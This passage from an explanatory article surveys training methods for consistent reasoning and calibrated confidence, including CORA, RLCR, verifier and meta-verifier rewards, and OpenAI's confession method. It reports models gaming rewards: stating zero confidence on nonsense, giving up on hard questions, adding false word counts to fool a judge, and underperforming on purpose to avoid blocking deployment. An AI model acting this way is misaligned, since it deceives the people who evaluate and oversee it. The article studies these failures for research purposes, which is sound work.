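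The filter also changes the verdict without changing the findings. If it overturns a mistaken rejection, the output accepts the code but still lists the defects the model invented. The filtered verdicts are therefore more accurate but less consistent with the findings, and a developer should discard the explanation whenever the filter reverses a verdict.

### Rewarding consistency

Cao and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained models to make their reasoning and answers agree. Their method, CORA, adds a reward for consistency to the usual reward for a right answer. A small classifier uses the question, reasoning and answer to estimate how likely the reasoning is to support the answer. The classifier matched GPT-5's labels on 87% of held-out examples, but on only 81% of the maths examples.

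The training method compares several outputs for the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Late in training, the outputs for a question are often all right or all wrong, so differences in consistency can dominate if the two rewards are simply added. CORA therefore standardises each reward separately:

advantage = α × (task reward − its mean) ÷ its standard deviation + β × (consistency reward − its mean) ÷ its standard deviation

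The table compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Perception: inconsistent | Perception: accuracy | Puzzles: inconsistent | Puzzles: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency reward | 8.1% | 77.8% | 16.3% | 76.1% |
| Rewards added together | 1.2% | 76.1% | 0.6% | 75.3% |
| CORA | 7.4% | 78.2% | 3.4% | 76.6% |

Adding the rewards together almost eliminated inconsistency on both tasks but made the answers slightly less accurate than with no consistency reward. This is good evidence that a model can learn to be more consistent without becoming more accurate.

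CORA did better, but its results on the illustrated maths problems in MathVision raise the same concern. The share of outputs that were consistent but wrong rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. Many of these would probably have been wrong anyway, since the share that were inconsistent and wrong fell from 59.2% to 29.8%, and overall accuracy rose. Consistent outputs became more common, but they were no more likely to be right after CORA (22%) than before (23%).

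Rewards based on a fixed rule can have loopholes too, like the empty impressions that pass Du and colleagues' radiology rule.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A proper scoring rule ties the reward to whether the answer is true. In their method RLCR, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the answer has a chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is:

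q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (p − q)²

The model does best by stating a confidence p equal to q, the probability that its answer is right. Its expected score is then q², which increases with q, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The point for a right answer is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly states its confidence q has an expected reward of −q(1 − q). At 60% confidence, that is −0.24, but the model can get 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. This happened when Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on the Brier score alone in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

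Giving the Brier score too much weight can make it better for a model to give up on hard questions. If the score counts double, the expected reward for reporting an honest confidence is q(2q − 1), where q is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when q is below 50%, so the model does better to give up. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA, a reading test, with some of the source texts removed.

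| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Some models trained on rewards with this flaw answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so their confidence matched their accuracy only because they no longer attempted an answer. The effect is hard to predict, since doubling the Brier score made almost no difference on one set of maths problems and reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward avoids this flaw if, among other conditions, the expected reward for an honest confidence never falls as the chance of being right rises.

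With the right balance, the method works well on questions like those used in training. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on a similar version of HotpotQA. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered the ECE to 0.34. On six other datasets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still high.

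RLCR rewards only the final answer and its confidence, so a model could reach a correct answer through false findings and still get the full reward. Using this method for code review would require a true-or-false label for each finding, and such labels are much more expensive than an answer key.

### A failed attempt and its rescue

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples that contain a suitable confidence. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidences were nearly all at the top of the scale. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers to each question set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

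The pre-registered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. After this training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model learned to state 95% confidence regardless of the question.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control trained on the same answers with shuffled confidences scored 0.501, so the model had learned more than a new format. However, the trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Its answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those at 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Recalibration could correct these gaps on similar questions.

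Accuracy was still only 49.7%. The training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence, and Cacioli acknowledges that this may have made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart instead of improving the model's judgement. The successful result also came from an unplanned analysis of one small model, trained once. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

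### Rewarding a sound analysis

Of the training methods here, the one in Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, deals most directly with false findings. They first trained a verifier to read a proof, list its problems, and give it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). If its output was in the right format, its reward was:

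1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, the verifier could get full marks for assessing a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the problems. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade removed most of the benefit of inventing problems.

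The meta-verifier's average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier had also supplied part of the reward during training, so some of the increase could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. New grades from human experts would be better evidence.

The next step was to train a model to write a proof and then analyse it. Without this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its new reward was:

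reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-analysis score)

self-analysis score = (1 − |model's own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the analysis

The format term is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier supplies the proof score and grades the analysis. If the format is right and the analysis gets full marks for quality, a model that submits a fatally flawed proof and admits the flaw earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.24. If the model claims that the same proof is perfect, the self-analysis score is also 0 and the model earns nothing. A correct proof with a correct assessment earns 0.76 + 0.24 = 1. The table gives all nine combinations.

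| Verifier's score for the proof | Model gives itself 1 | Model gives itself 0.5 | Model gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

An analysis that supports the wrong score would probably lose marks for quality too, so the rewards for inaccurate self-assessment are upper limits. In every row, the model earns the most by giving itself the verifier's score. It also gains nothing by deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting it, since that earns at most 0.24.

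However, the reward does not train the model to report calibrated confidence. Suppose a proof is either perfect, with probability q, or fatally flawed. Calling it perfect has an expected reward of q, while calling it flawed has an expected reward of 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q). The first is higher whenever q is above 50%, so a model that is 60% sure its proof is perfect maximizes its expected reward by giving it full marks. This happens because the formula uses an absolute difference, which is not a proper scoring rule.

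The models may also share the same blind spots. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a proof counted as correct if no analysis found a problem that meta-verification confirmed. If the verifier kept missing a flaw, the models would all agree that the proof was correct, and the proof-writing model would earn full marks for calling it perfect.

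Human grading provides the strongest evidence that this did not happen often. Experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. Shao and colleagues also report that when the system failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified real faults in its proof, but they don't give a rate. Some of their other results, including the benefit of repeated self-correction, rely on the verifier's own scores.

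### Rewarding honesty in a separate report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for tasks where nobody has labelled the right answer. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

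Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty can be the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession, even though the judge can make mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests with a trick, so the trick has the higher expected reward. When the model then has to confess, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can support an honest admission by pointing to the trick in its own code, and if the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, honesty has the higher expected reward.

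In one experiment that supports this, a model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to put a false word count such as "(12)" after a sentence, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

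Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%. It defines this as the chance that the model breaks its instructions and then doesn't confess. Because the rate also counts cases where the model follows its instructions, the share of violations that go unconfessed is higher unless the model breaks its instructions every time. If it broke them in half the cases, for example, 8.8% of violations would go unconfessed.

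Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state clearly that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a score that would have prevented its deployment.

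The argument for honesty is weaker when misconduct is hard to explain or detect. If a judge catches a hidden shortcut 1% of the time but misunderstands an honest account of it 10% of the time, hiding the shortcut would earn more reward. The method also depends on keeping the two rewards separate. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* points out that using confessions to train away bad behaviour could make the confessions less effective, because it would also favour models that conceal the behaviour.

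OpenAI calls the confession method a proof of concept and stresses that it reveals bad behaviour but does not prevent it. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced a model, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's reasoning.

Nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Rewarding honesty can't correct these errors, because a model can sincerely confirm a wrong answer in its confession. For example, a reviewer that didn't notice the payments function drops the cents couldn't confess to missing the bug.
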